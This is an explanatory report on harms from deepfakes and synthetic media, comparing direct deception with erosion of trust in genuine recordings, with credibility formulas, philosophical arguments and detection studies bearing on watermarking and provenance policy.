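# Direct deception and trust erosion from synthetic media: the evidence on each, and which should drive provenance and watermarking policy

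## What are the two kinds of harm?

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has wholly or partly generated or altered. Much of this material, such as film effects and advertising, is harmless. Most of the worry concerns deepfakes, which are synthetic media that show a real person, place or event in a way that could pass as a genuine recording. Deepfakes can do harm by deceiving people, and also by leading people who know that deepfakes exist to stop believing genuine recordings. Governments and technology companies have responded with tools that mark synthetic files or authenticate real ones, and which harm is larger matters for how those tools are designed. Two cases from spring 2026 show the difference between the two harms.

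On 8 April a two-year-old wolf named Neukgu dug his way out of a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. Within hours a man posted an AI-generated picture of the wolf trotting down a city street. The city government and major media outlets shared it, according to AFP's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026), and AFP also distributed the picture before withdrawing it. According to PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026), the search team moved its efforts, officials showed the picture at a press briefing, and residents received an emergency text message. Police said the image had delayed the capture by up to nine days. That is an upper limit, since the wolf was at large for nine days in total and also got away after several other sightings. It is better established that the picture diverted the search, which happened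 because the people in charge believed it was a real photograph.

A month earlier, during the Iran war, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. On 12 March he gave a press briefing on video. Social media users shared a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and claimed that AI had made the whole address. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, established that he had five fingers on each hand throughout the video. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the footage was AI-generated, according to the fact-checking site BOOM. Netanyahu then posted a video of himself in a café, holding up both hands. Doubters replied that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, when it actually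 showed 2026. The café published its own pictures of the visit, and a deepfake detection company found no sign of AI in the video. Tuquero reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared about 218,000 times across six platforms in nine days, though this figure doesn't measure how many people believed it.

The Daejeon search is a case of direct deception, the harm done when someone believes a specific fake. The reception of Netanyahu's videos is a case of ambient trust erosion, the harm done when people doubt, dismiss or stop checking genuine material because they know fakes exist. Direct deception is usually easier to investigate because there is a file, someone who made it and someone who acted on it, while trust erosion may not involve any particular fake.

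Trust erosion is also a looser category, with four parts that researchers have to measure in different ways. Evidence for one part is weak evidence for the others.

The most obvious part of trust erosion is doubt about a specific genuine item, such as the café video. Experimenters can measure it by showing people a real recording and asking whether they think it is real.

An interested party can also falsely call genuine evidence fake, and the benefit they gain by doing so is usually called the liar's dividend. A false denial produces this benefit only if it sways the audience. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, a criminal case in which the defence tried to exclude a video of sexual abuse partly on the ground that modern AI can produce convincing fabrications. The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and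 the tattoo on the defendant's hand. His lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this recording. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction, so the defendant gained nothing by suggesting the video was a deepfake. To find out whether denial helps more generally, researchers have to compare how audiences treat an accused person who claims the evidence is fake with how they treat one who does not.

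A third part is lower general trust in news, which surveys track. Trust can fall even if no one misjudges a recording. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as politicians' attacks on the press, so a decline since deepfakes appeared does not by itself show that deepfakes contributed to it.

The last part is epistemic fatigue, which means giving up on telling true from false because checking takes too much effort. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the *New York Times* when discussing the Netanyahu rumours that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it" (Citizen Lab, *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video*, 2026). Someone in this state may have no opinion about whether a given clip is real, so asking whether they believe it will miss the problem. Behaviour is better evidence, such as whether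 people still check and still follow the news.

### Two errors

Direct deception happens when someone accepts a fake recording as genuine. The opposite error is doubting a specific genuine recording, and a successful liar's dividend depends on it. Psychologists analyse such errors with signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* sets out the theory's four outcomes: accepting what is true (a hit), rejecting what is true (a miss), accepting what is false (a false alarm) and rejecting what is false (a correct rejection). It then equates the problem of susceptibility to misinformation with the causes of false alarms. This is a natural choice if the worry is deception, but it excludes the people who dismissed Netanyahu's briefing, since their error was a miss.

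The framework separates two qualities that a single accuracy score combines. Discernment is how well a person tells genuine items from fake ones. Response bias is a tendency to answer "real" or "fake" regardless of the item. The table gives invented results for five viewers who each judge 50 genuine items and 50 fakes. Discernment here is the percentage of genuine items accepted minus the percentage of fakes accepted. Response bias is the percentage of genuine items rejected minus the percentage of fakes accepted, so a positive number means the viewer tends to answer "fake".

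| Viewer | Genuine accepted | Genuine rejected | Fakes accepted | Fakes rejected | Discernment | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Trusting | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 | −20 |
| Suspicious | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 60 | +20 |
| Calls everything real | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Calls everything fake | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | +100 |

The balanced, trusting and suspicious viewers each get 80 of the 100 right and have the same discernment, yet the trusting viewer falls for three times as many fakes as the suspicious one. The suspicious viewer would therefore look the most skilled in a study that showed only fakes, and the trusting viewer would look the most skilled in one that showed only genuine recordings.

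A viewer who calls every recording fake is never directly deceived by one, but also learns nothing from real footage of a flood or a beating. This viewer's judgment is the same for every recording, so it gives no information about which ones are real. A policy that aimed only to reduce belief in fakes could succeed by producing more viewers like this.

Many studies use the standard signal detection formulas instead of simple subtraction. In these formulas, H is the share of genuine items a person accepts, F is the share of fakes they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures discernment. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures response bias and is positive for someone who leans towards "fake". The formulas do not agree exactly with subtraction, since d′ is 1.81 for both the trusting and the suspicious viewer and 1.68 for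 the balanced one. Small differences in discernment between studies may therefore reflect the choice of measure.

The harm from leaning toward suspicion or trust depends on how common fakes are. If only 50 of 1,000 items are fake and the viewers keep the same error rates, the suspicious viewer accepts 5 fakes and rejects 285 genuine items, while the trusting viewer accepts 15 fakes and rejects 95 genuine items. Suspicion prevents ten deceptions but leads to 190 more genuine items being rejected. That trade-off might still make sense for a bank clerk about to transfer millions on the basis of a video call, since a wrong rejection only means making a second phone call, but it looks much worse for someone trying to follow a war.

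People seem to lean towards suspicion, at least with news headlines. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 experimental articles with about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardised difference of 1.12). They were also slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (0.32). They were clearly too sceptical of headlines that went against their own political side, but showed no reliable leaning either way on headlines that favoured it. Most of this research used headlines that fact-checkers had already judged, not synthetic video, so it is only indirect evidence of how people treat deepfakes.

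Training can affect the two qualities separately. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier course on AI-generated faces that improved accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Those participants had partly learned to say "fake" more often. In their own experiment, Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson and had them judge images before and after. Overall accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, and most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by 14 points. With so few participants, the estimate for real images is rough (95% interval about 1 to 28 points), but it suggests that teaching people to spot fakes need not make them distrust real images.

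### Where the distinction comes from

The fear that people might stop caring what is real is older than most of the evidence about it. In February 2018, BuzzFeed News published *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), an interview with the technologist Aviv Ovadya about a coming "infocalypse" whose dangers included "reality apathy". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comfortably Numb* later described this as a numbness caused by an overload of false and negative content, which leads people to disengage from the world altogether. Epistemic fatigue is a narrower idea that covers only the effort of checking. In spring 2018, Ovadya asked in *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (Ovadya, 2018) which would hurt civilisation more, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". He did not answer the question and had no data to do so.

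Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron, gave the sharper statement in *Deep Fakes*, posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. Most of the harms they survey come from fakes that people believe, such as blackmail, sabotaged careers, and a forged recording on the eve of an election. They then describe a harm "different in kind", because some of the most dangerous lies are denials. *Deep Fakes* gives two ways in which deepfakes help a person deny the truth. A guilty person might produce a fake that contradicts the accusation, but someone may expose it. Or the person might call the genuine recording a deepfake, which requires no technology, only an audience that has heard of deepfakes. Chesney and Citron named this second form of denial the liar's dividend.

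Chesney and Citron's argument implies that the liar's dividend should grow as public education succeeds, because false denials become more plausible as people learn that video can be faked. They also expected partisans to use the existence of deepfakes as an excuse for rejecting evidence they disliked. In 2019 these were predictions, based on the psychology of belief and on how the phrase "fake news" had been used.

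More recently, the computer scientist Ferrara (2026) kept this division in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calling the two failures credulity and cynicism. He argues that either one helps actors who profit from confusion and delay, and that everyone bears an "epistemic tax", the extra time and money spent establishing what happened. His paper is a conceptual argument with illustrative cases and does not measure the size of the tax.

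The two harms can also reinforce each other. While people were dismissing Netanyahu's real briefing, a video that appeared to be AI-generated showed a man resembling him lying on rubble, and a dubious screenshot appeared to show his office calling reports on his status unconfirmed. Believing such material gave people a reason to think the briefing was fake, and they then lost the best evidence against the rumour. Rejecting a genuine recording left them with a false belief, much as accepting a forged one would have.

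Some harm requires no false belief. Sexual deepfakes are the main example. An advocate for victims told the Chinese journalist 郝 (2026), in *用AI伪造色情影像1141份，在韩留学中国博士生获刑1年半*, that the humiliation is real even when others know the images are false. Having to check whether an image is real can also cause harm. After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, an apparently AI-generated picture showed severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains there for about an hour and a half while it inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services (1News, 2025). The possibility of damage was enough to stop the trains, even if nobody was convinced the bridge was broken. The rail minister, Hendy (2025), told Parliament in *Railways* that the company had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report.

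### Watermarks, AI labels and signed provenance

Watermarks are one of the three main tools that policy on synthetic media relies on. A watermark is a machine-readable signal that an AI system embeds in the content it generates. Viewers normally cannot see it, so someone has to run a detector to find it. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI's Verify tool found a SynthID watermark in a video of an officer rescuing a bear cub, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026).

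An AI label is a visible notice that content was made or altered with AI. Either the platform or the person posting the content can add it. For example, a fake security-camera clip of a shark in a Florida canal carried a label from Meta on Instagram and the creator's own disclaimer on TikTok and Facebook (Lead Stories, *FAKE Security Camera Video Shows A Large Bull Shark Near Dock*, 2026). Labelling some items may also increase belief in unlabelled ones, which is called the implied authenticity effect.

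Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited. The best-known version is the C2PA standard, which is presented to the public as Content Credentials. Software can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether anyone has changed it since. In 2018, Ovadya called for something similar, "authenticity infrastructure" that could confirm that a camera had captured a video at a particular time and place. He doubted that labelling forgeries would be enough.

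Watermarks and AI labels identify synthetic media, whereas signed provenance can provide evidence that media is genuine. Finding no watermark in the café video would have proved little, because a fake from a system that doesn't add watermarks would give the same result. A valid signature from the camera could have shown doubters where the file came from, if they were willing to look at it.

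## Why would fakes make genuine recordings less believable?

Many people refused to believe Netanyahu's café video even though it was genuine. Some of them probably wanted the rumour of his death to be true. But even a fair-minded viewer has some reason to doubt a recording that looks normal, because good fakes look normal too. The strength of that reason depends mainly on how many fakes the viewer thinks there are and how often fakes escape notice.

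### A formula for credibility

Imagine a viewer who comes across 1,000 recordings and believes that 300 of them are fake. She inspects each one, by eye or with software, and 95 percent of the genuine recordings pass, as do half of the fakes. That means 665 genuine recordings and 150 fakes pass, so she should give any recording that passes a 0.82 probability (665 out of 815) of being genuine.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, gives the general form. Let p be the share of recordings the viewer believes to be fake, r the chance that a genuine recording passes and q the chance that a fake passes. The credibility of a recording that has passed is then

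(1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + pq).

The numerator counts the genuine recordings that pass, and the denominator counts all recordings that pass. The same reasoning gives the credibility of a recording that fails. The table keeps r at 0.95.

| Believed share of fakes (p) | Chance a fake passes (q) | Credibility after passing | Credibility after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
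| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Better fakes lower a recording's credibility only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a viewer who thinks fakes are rare, but from 0.82 to 0.71 for a viewer who thinks three recordings in ten are fake. That 0.71 is barely above the 0.70 she would have given the recording before inspecting it. A viewer with epistemic fatigue no longer inspects anything, so she gives every recording that same 0.70.

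The last column may help explain the reaction to Netanyahu's press briefing, where a screenshot seemed to show six fingers. A viewer who expects few fakes should still think a recording with an odd-looking detail is probably genuine (a probability of 0.83) and attribute the detail to compression or the camera angle. A viewer who expects many fakes should put the probability that it is genuine at only 0.19. Expecting fakes therefore lowers trust in genuine recordings more when they have ordinary glitches than when they are clean.

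In the formula, p is the share of recordings that the viewer believes are fake, which may differ from the real share. Suppose only 2 percent of recordings are fake, but alarming news coverage has convinced her that 30 percent are. She will give a credibility of 0.82 to recordings that pass her inspection, although 99 percent of them are genuine. She will also dismiss the recordings that fail, although five in six of those are genuine. This can happen even if she has never seen a fake. A news story claiming that fakes have become undetectable would have a similar effect by raising her estimate of q.

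Chesney and Citron's prediction that public education would help liars relies on this mechanism. Experiments have to test whether warnings make people doubt genuine items. In principle, a warning could also make people's judgments more accurate. If 30 percent of recordings were fake and a viewer believed only 2 percent were, she would be far too trusting, and a warning would correct her.

### Adding marks and signatures

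The formula also shows how watermarks, AI labels and signed provenance should affect a viewer who knows how widely people use them. The starting point is again the case in which she believes 300 of 1,000 recordings are fake and half of the fakes pass.

Suppose that marks identify half of all fakes and never appear on genuine recordings. The viewer can set aside the 150 marked fakes. Of the 150 unmarked fakes, 75 pass inspection, so an unmarked recording that passes now has a credibility of 665/740, or 0.90. Genuine recordings become more believable, but so do the 75 fakes that passed, because the viewer cannot tell them apart. This is the implied authenticity effect, which experimenters have also measured. In the formula, it results from the viewer's correct inference.

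Viewers will trust unmarked recordings too much if the marks miss the most dangerous fakes. People who intend to deceive have good reason to choose tools that do not add marks. Suppose the marked fakes would have passed as genuine 20 percent of the time and the unmarked ones pass 80 percent of the time, so the overall average is still 50 percent. Then 120 unmarked fakes pass, and the probability that an unmarked recording is genuine is 0.85. A viewer who does not know that the marks caught mainly the clumsy fakes will still put it at 0.90.

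Signing marks genuine recordings instead of fakes. If 80 percent of genuine recordings carry a valid signature that nobody can forge, the viewer can be sure of those. Of the 140 unsigned genuine recordings that remain, 133 pass, along with 150 fakes, so the credibility of an unsigned recording falls from 0.82 to 0.47. Average credibility across all genuine recordings that pass still rises, to about 0.89, but only people whose devices sign benefit, and a bystander with an old phone is worse off. Marking half of the fakes as well would raise the credibility of an unsigned recording to 0.64.

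Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the same formula to political recordings in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They treat the inspection as a detector with a sensitivity of 1 − q and a false-positive rate of 1 − r, which they set at 5 percent, and they add the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. If the detector catches 70 percent of fakes and no recordings are signed, the credibility of a recording that passes (the probability that it is genuine) is 97 percent when one recording in ten is synthetic and 88 percent when three in ten are. When three in ten are synthetic, a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes keeps credibility at 96 percent. If 90 percent of genuine recordings are then signed, the credibility of an unsigned recording that passes falls to 69 percent.

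Darapaneni and colleagues regard the drop in credibility of unsigned genuine recordings as the way signing is supposed to work. Once most authentic recordings are signed, a missing signature becomes evidence of fakery, and anyone who wants a recording to be believed has a reason to sign it. But by their own numbers, the benefit seems to depend heavily on how good detection is. With the stronger detector, signing 90 percent of genuine recordings raises their average credibility only from 96 to 97 percent, while the unsigned tenth lose 27 points. With the weaker detector, the average rises from 88 to 94 percent. Their case for signing as the lasting remedy therefore depends on their claim that detectors get worse as generators improve. They also say that few recordings are currently signed, so few viewers today have reason to doubt a recording because it lacks a signature.

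Darapaneni and colleagues' version of the model has two weaknesses as an account of trust erosion. They introduce the liar's dividend as depending on how common people believe fabrication to be, but their formula uses the actual share of synthetic recordings, so public alarm about fakes has no effect on the result. They also define the liar's dividend as one minus credibility, which measures the doubt people already have about a recording before anyone denies it. A liar gains only the extra doubt that the denial creates, which could be large or close to zero. They concede a more basic problem, that voters mostly do not update their beliefs in this way.

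### Is the loss a matter of degree?

In the formula, credibility falls smoothly as fakes become more common or more convincing. Some philosophers think deepfakes also threaten something that this gradual decline doesn't capture. Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings have a special role in keeping people honest. Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, or what others tell them. Testimony is reasonably reliable partly because speakers who lie or talk carelessly may be found out, and recordings make that more likely.

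Rini describes two ways recordings keep testimony honest. Sometimes a recording directly corrects false testimony. President Nixon denied for months in 1974 that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. More often, she thinks, the effect is preventive. People who know a camera or phone may have been running are more careful about what they say, even if no recording ever comes out.

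Rini fears what she calls backstop crises, in which a recording contradicts someone powerful, that person calls it a deepfake, and experts argue for weeks without settling it. Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official, tried a weaker denial in 2018, before most people had heard of deepfakes. Confronted with a reporter's audio recording of him harassing her, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his own. The public did not believe him, and he resigned. Rini expects such denials to become harder to dismiss. After enough of these disputes, she argues, people would trust a video only as much as they trust the person who made it, as they do with a painting. Video would then be another form of testimony, and people could no longer use it to check other testimony independently. She considers this a greater danger than people believing fakes.

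One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, and no such collapse followed. Rini replies that video feels closer to direct experience than a still image does, and that machine learning makes it easy to flood the public with conflicting fakes and to produce a new one when someone challenges the first. Her most interesting reply is that people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop because they could check them against video. When an odd photograph of Joe Biden and his wife circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for video of the same moment to see what had happened. If she is right, the history of photography is weaker evidence that trust in video will last than it seems, because there is no comparable way to check video.

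Don Fallis is similarly concerned, but his argument is much closer to the formula. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to viewers. Harris explains the argument in *Real Fakes* (2022) using Fallis's comparison with snakes. A venomous coral snake's colouring warns predators away, but some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. The colouring is informative only to the extent that a venomous snake is more likely to have it than a harmless one, so each mimic makes it a less reliable warning.

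An example with invented numbers shows how this works for video. A viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a minister took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20 percent chance that a video of it would surface. If he did not, there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone would release a convincing fake. Seeing such a video should raise her estimate from 10 to 96 percent. If cheap deepfakes increase the chance of a convincing fake to 5 percent, the same video is still evidence, but it should raise her estimate only to 31 percent.

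In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis said that where deepfakes are cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". Rini makes a similar comparison with painting, but Fallis treats the evidential value of a drawing as the low end of a scale. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more likely but argues, using a fuller model of animal signalling, that the threat might still be negligible. The two positions are compatible, since the formula gives a negligible loss when p is 0.02 and a serious one when p is 0.3.

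Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects Rini's starting point. He argues that recordings never gave people knowledge independently of other people. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and someone who watches a video also relies on a practice of filming, editing and publishing. The practice deserves trust when its members follow sensible norms and punish those who break them. On this view, deepfakes break norms that people were already breaking with misleading edits and old footage passed off as new. They make recordings somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of evidence a recording is.

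Habgood-Coote draws much of his support from history. In 1869, after the photographer William Mumler had sold pictures of supposed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert sold staged and pasted-together images of atrocities by the Paris Commune. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. American newspapers routinely altered photographs in this period, and Habgood-Coote credits their later reliability to news photographers who made "faker" an insult within their profession.

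This history is good evidence against the idea that photographs were reliably accurate before AI, but weaker evidence that trust will recover again. Newspapers could dismiss a photographer who faked pictures, whereas an anonymous account has no employer and can reappear under another name. Habgood-Coote also relied on the deepfakes of 2022, which he found unconvincing and hard to make. Darapaneni and colleagues write that making a convincing clip took a studio's budget in 2022 but only a consumer laptop by 2024. Habgood-Coote's main argument still holds because it concerns norms, but those norms now have to restrain far more people.

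### What each view predicts

If Rini is right, famous disputes over authenticity should reduce trust in all recordings, and public figures should become more careless with the truth as they stop fearing that recordings will expose them. If Fallis is right, trust should fall as fakes become more common and convincing, and recover when detection or authentication improves. Habgood-Coote's argument implies that trust should depend on how well publishers and platforms police fakery. Trust in a strict broadcaster could then survive improvements in generators, while trust in publishers and platforms with lax policing could collapse without any new technology.

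Evidence that people trust some video sources more than others would not settle the dispute because, as Habgood-Coote notes, Rini could answer that viewers who have to rank their sources are already treating video as testimony. Her prediction about careless speech is a better test because the other two do not make it, but careless speech is hard to measure and she offers no data on it.

She wrote in 2020 that people might have little reason to trust strangers' testimony "within a few years", but recordings still seem to carry weight. Netanyahu answered the rumour of his death with a video, which would have been pointless if people trusted a recording no more than his word. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction in a case that relied on a recording. However, the argument over spilled coffee and the date on a screen looks very much like the backstop crisis she described.

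### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a single p for every recording, but viewers consider who published it. Someone might expect 2 percent of a broadcaster's footage to be fake and 30 percent of footage from anonymous accounts. The same clip would then have a credibility of 0.99 from the broadcaster and 0.82 from an anonymous account. Harris argues that people can protect much of their knowledge by paying attention to the source of a recording. But trusted sources sometimes fail, as AFP did with the picture of the escaped wolf, and relying on them excludes unknown witnesses. Rini points out that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a disbelieving public, and those videos usually come from unknown bystanders.

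A second recording of the same event can make the first more believable. In 2016, Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and claimed that no camera had captured it, but journalists then found two recordings from different angles. Suppose a recording has a 0.82 probability of being genuine, and a second angle is ten times as likely to turn up if the first is genuine as if it is fake. Finding a second angle then raises the probability to 0.98. If fakers can produce matching angles so easily that the second is only twice as likely, the probability rises to 0.90. Corroboration therefore remains valuable as fakes improve, but mainly when the recordings come from people who could not easily have worked together.

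Motive also matters. Harris compares a video of a politician using a slur with one of the same politician uttering a platitude. Both are easy to fake, and equally so, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. He concludes that the threat comes from how likely people are to produce and spread convincing fakes of a given kind, which depends on their motives as well as their tools. Viewers should therefore use a higher p for a recording of a scandal that breaks just before an election than for one of a routine speech. But when scandal recordings are genuine, they matter most, and a guilty politician has the most reason to deny them.

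Whether viewers believe a fake depends on how plausible its content seems, as well as on its technical quality. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes the conclusions of both Fallis and Rini, partly because he doubts that deepfake technology is well suited to producing believable political misinformation. A flawless video may still fail to convince viewers if it shows someone acting wildly out of character. Partisan viewers will disagree about what is out of character, so they can watch the same video and reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on how common fakes are.

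## Do people believe fakes, and do fakes change their minds?

The examples above assumed that viewers judge 95 percent of genuine recordings to be real. When researchers ask ordinary people to sort real clips from AI-generated ones, the figure is usually much lower.

### Telling real video from fake

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips, half of them real, and asked which were AI-generated. The viewers judged 64 percent of the real clips and 57 percent of the AI clips correctly. They caught 79 percent of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43 percent of those Google's Veo 3 had made from text. They called the other 57 percent of the Veo 3 clips real, not much less than the 64 percent for real clips. Among the real clips, they misjudged nature scenes most often, getting only about 48 percent right. Each technique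 supplied just six clips, so the ranking of techniques could easily change with other material.

Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that viewers tended to assume that clips were synthetic, but their figures show a slight tendency to assume the clips were real. Half of the clips were AI-generated, and viewers answered "AI" about 47 percent of the time. Viewers rejected so many real clips because they were poor at telling real clips from synthetic ones.

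A larger experiment gave similar results. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and showed each of them 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. The fakes were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified about 63 percent of the real clips and 62 percent of the fakes, with no reliable bias toward calling clips real or fake. At these error rates, a viewer learns very little from how a clip looks. If she believes 30 percent of recordings are fake, she should start with a 70 percent probability that a clip is genuine, then raise it to 79 percent if the clip looks real to her or lower it to 58 percent if it looks fake.

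Many participants also misjudged their own ability. The least accurate quarter got 45 percent right but had expected 59 percent, while the most accurate quarter got 82 percent but had expected only 64 percent. Overconfident participants were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that confident mistakes can help fakes spread and keep genuine clips from spreading.

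For news, the most relevant test used footage of wars, disasters and public emergencies. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators the opening frames of real clips and had them generate the rest. Twenty reviewers then labelled each clip as real, generated or uncertain. They called real clips "generated" in 23 percent of their judgments and generated clips "real" in 34 percent. They leaned towards "real" even though the collection has nearly nine generated clips for every real one. Reviewers caught 76 percent of the fakes from OmniWeaving, an open-source model, but 45 percent of those from Kling and 41 percent of those from Seedance 2.0, both commercial products.

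Software was also unreliable at detecting fakes. Liang and colleagues selected 633 generated clips that five reviewers had all called real, and paired each with the real clip it came from. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 55 percent on these pairs, where guessing would score 50. The researchers also compressed and shrank videos, dropped frames and added a news badge to imitate the effects of reposting. Detectors based on specially trained multimodal models then caught an average of 1.4 percent of fakes, down from 46 percent.

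People judge some material much more accurately. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses data from about 1,667 people who judged 20 portraits each. They correctly identified 86 percent of the real photographs and 85 percent of the AI portraits. However, the AI portraits included images from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, which are no longer recent systems, and people know how to examine a still face.

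The table puts the results side by side, using the subtraction measures of discernment and response bias (negative for a leaning towards "real").

| Study | Material | Genuine called fake (%) | Fakes called genuine (%) | Discernment | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Short silent clips | 36 | 43 | 21 | −7 |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 37 | 38 | 25 | −2 |
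| Liang and colleagues, all generators | Crisis footage | 23 | 34 | 38 | −11 |
| Liang and colleagues, Seedance 2.0 only | Crisis footage | 23 | 52 | 20 | −29 |
| *Frontier vision-language models* | Portraits | 14 | 15 | 70 | −1 |

Earlier research found similarly weak performance. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large 2024 cross-country study by Frank and colleagues, in which people often did no better than chance on images, audio and text, and tended to think AI material was human-made. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that several older studies found a bias towards answering "real", and that detection performance keeps changing because viewers learn while generators improve. The bias is small in Xue and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people now expect to see AI video. However, the studies used such different material that the difference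 is weak evidence of a change over time.

### Fake voices

Voices may be harder to judge than video. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, and thought a cloned voice belonged to the person it imitated about 80 percent of the time. The second figure matters more for fraud, since a caller who pretends to be someone's daughter mainly needs to sound like her.

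Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people 16 short recordings of scam calls. Two men read half of them, and two synthetic voices read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners correctly told human from AI only 37.5 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them judged six of the eight synthetic recordings to be human and five of the eight human recordings to be AI. With only four voices, the result may reflect those particular speakers more than synthetic speech in general. The men also read aloud scripted hesitations such as "uh", which could have made them sound artificial.

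Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. The listeners left 96 percent of the authentic speech unmarked, but marked only 8 percent of the speech in fully synthetic recordings. The 8 percent figure could understate how many of the fakes they recognized, because someone who marked one suspicious second in a ten-second fake would score only about 10 percent, even if that second had convinced them that the whole recording was fake.

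### Is a fake video more persuasive than a written lie?

A viewer can be wrong about where a clip came from without changing her mind about anything. Weikmann et al. point out in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers know little about how much misleading images change beliefs, because earlier studies focused on whether people find them credible. To measure what video adds, researchers need to compare a fake video with the same falsehood in another form.

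In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested a political deepfake on about 5,750 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants scrolled through a feed that resembled Facebook and contained real news about the Democratic primary. For some, the feed also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42 percent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 percent and the text 42 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people think less of Warren, but not significantly more so than the other formats or an ordinary attack advertisement did.

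If this result holds generally, most of the deception comes from the story rather than the video. Marking fake videos would then protect fewer people than the videos fool, because a liar could fool most of them by telling the same story in writing.

In a second experiment, the same participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21 percent recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Lucas finds this reassuring, because a fake becomes less believable as its content becomes more scandalous. That may be true of political scandals, but a plausible fake can still do harm, as the picture of the escaped wolf did.

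Party loyalty affected judgments of genuine videos more than judgments of deepfakes. Half of Republicans, but only 20 percent of Democrats, believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Eighty-one percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats believed a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19. Barari and colleagues suggest that deepfakes may therefore erode trust in media even though they are not uniquely deceptive. Their experiment shows that people reject inconvenient recordings, but it can't show how much of this is due to deepfakes, since partisans might have rejected the same recordings before deepfakes existed.

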